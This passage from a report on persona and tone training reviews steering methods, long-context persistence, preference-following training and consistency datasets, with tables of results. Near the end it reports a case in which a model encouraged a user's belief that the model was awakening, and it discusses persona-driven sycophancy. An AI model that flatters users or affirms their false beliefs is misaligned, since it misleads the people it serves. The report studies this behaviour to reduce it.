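SKOP kept nearly all of the steering effect and lost about one point on IFBench instead of 15, though it still lost almost nine on GSM8K. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other steering methods because Luo and colleagues chose the strength that produced the most of each behaviour and used it for the ability tests too. A developer who accepted a weaker effect would have lost less ability. But when the researchers increased the strength, ability fell much faster with ordinary steering than with SKOP.

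They then tested whether steering still works in a long context. This vector represented the instruction to wrap the whole reply in quotation marks, rather than a personality. The model had to find a fact hidden in a long text and give its answer in quotation marks.

| Measure and method | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format followed, ordinary steering | 88.5% | 65.5% | 36.4% |
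| Format followed, SKOP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 71.6% |
| Fact found, no steering | 100% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Fact found, ordinary steering | 99.5% | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Fact found, SKOP | 99.8% | 95.0% | 88.2% |

A steering vector's effect can weaken as a conversation gets longer, even when the vector is added at the same strength at every step, because the effect also depends on the other tokens in the context. With ordinary steering, it fell by more than half. Ordinary steering looked slightly better than SKOP at short lengths, so a short test would have made the method that failed later look better.

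This experiment used one model, one format rule and long texts instead of conversations. Methods that act on other parts of the model, such as capping, could give different results. Still, this is the only experiment in this section that measured both a steered behaviour and the model's task performance as the context grew, and both got worse.

### Training persistence itself

A developer could also accept that tone training may weaken persistence and train persistence directly. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this with user preferences in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* In their benchmark, PrefEval, a user might mention disliking jazz and, after unrelated conversation, ask what to do in New Orleans. Most of the models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, respected the preference less than 10% of the time after ten intervening turns. A reminder just before the question often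 helped a lot.

Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to behave as if it had received the reminder. They gave the model a preference, a reminder and a question with nothing in between, and saved its replies. They then removed the reminder, inserted zero, five or ten turns of unrelated conversation between the preference and the question, and trained the model to produce the saved replies.

After training, the model followed preferences on topics outside the training data better than it had with any of the prompting methods. The version trained with ten intervening turns also did much better in conversations with 70 such turns than the versions trained with fewer. The model learned to look back past irrelevant text, even over longer distances than in training. Its attention to the stated preference rose by up to 4.97%.

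The method would be easy to add to tone training, since each warm conversation could include a standing instruction and a long gap before the reply that tests it. But PrefEval scores only the final reply in each conversation, so it doesn't test whether the model keeps a rule in every reply. The intervening turns come from other people's chats, so the model never has to recover from its own lapses. The experiment also didn't test a persona, or whether the training lowered other abilities.

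In *ConsistentChat*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) tried to improve persistence by training on better conversations. They had a large Qwen model write about 15,000 dialogues. The model first planned all the user's questions, following a typical course such as diagnosing a problem and then refining the solution. It then wrote all the answers in one pass, so that early answers could take later questions into account. The researchers fine-tuned three base models on these dialogues.

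Two judge models rated, out of 10, how consistent each trained model stayed with the conversation and its assigned role. The Qwen2.5-7B base model averaged 7.32 after training on the new dialogues and 7.10 after training on ShareGPT. Qwen's standard chat version, which its developer had trained with far more resources, scored 7.63. The dialogues are therefore better than other public datasets for training a base model, but this doesn't show that they would improve a finished chat model.

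The results also don't show a slower decline. On another benchmark, the trained Qwen scored 8.07 on single-turn tasks and 8.38 on multi-turn ones, a difference of 0.31. The same base model trained on another dataset, UltraChat, scored 0.47 higher on multi-turn tasks than on single-turn ones, but its single-turn score was much lower, at 6.18. Most of the advantage of the new dialogues was already present on single-turn tasks. The Qwen model that judged this benchmark also wrote the training questions, so it may have favoured its own style.

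Chen and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that is more relevant to tone training because it used conversations from ShareGPT, as both warmth studies did. They sorted the conversations by consistency and trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 from each group. The average consistency score was 5.33 after training on the least consistent conversations, 6.55 after a random sample and 6.70 after the most consistent. Removing the least consistent conversations therefore seems to matter more than finding the most consistent ones. The model trained on the least consistent group also scored about a point lower on single-turn tasks, so those conversations may be poor in general.

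### Where independence is impossible

Some conflicts between persona and task would remain even with a perfect method. If no reply can have the trained tone and also obey the instruction, then

$$P(\text{tone}) + P(\text{rule}) \leq 1$$

A model that stays warm in 90% of its replies can follow the instruction "Use no emotional language" in at most 10% of them. It can follow the instruction more often only if it is warm less often. Training data can teach a model to drop its usual tone when instructed, as the data with tone matched to the task did to some extent, but the model then has to detect when an instruction overrides that tone. This is itself part of instruction following, so a developer can't train tone and instruction following entirely separately.

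Accuracy sets a similar limit when the user is wrong and the persona is defined by agreeing with them, because the model can't correct the user and stay in character. A warm tone doesn't create this conflict, since a reply can be kind and still correct the user.

In current models, changing a model's character can also change how readily it agrees with users. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that ready-made persona vectors can rival vectors built specifically to control sycophancy, though steering too hard with these vectors breaks the model. In one conversation in *The Assistant Axis*, a user became convinced that the model was awakening, and the model encouraged the idea. With capping, both its claims and its tone were more measured.

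If a customer tells the bakery's assistant that rye bread is safe for someone who can't eat gluten, the assistant has to correct the customer, even when its persona is warm. Training it on examples of warm disagreement would directly teach it to stay warm while correcting people.
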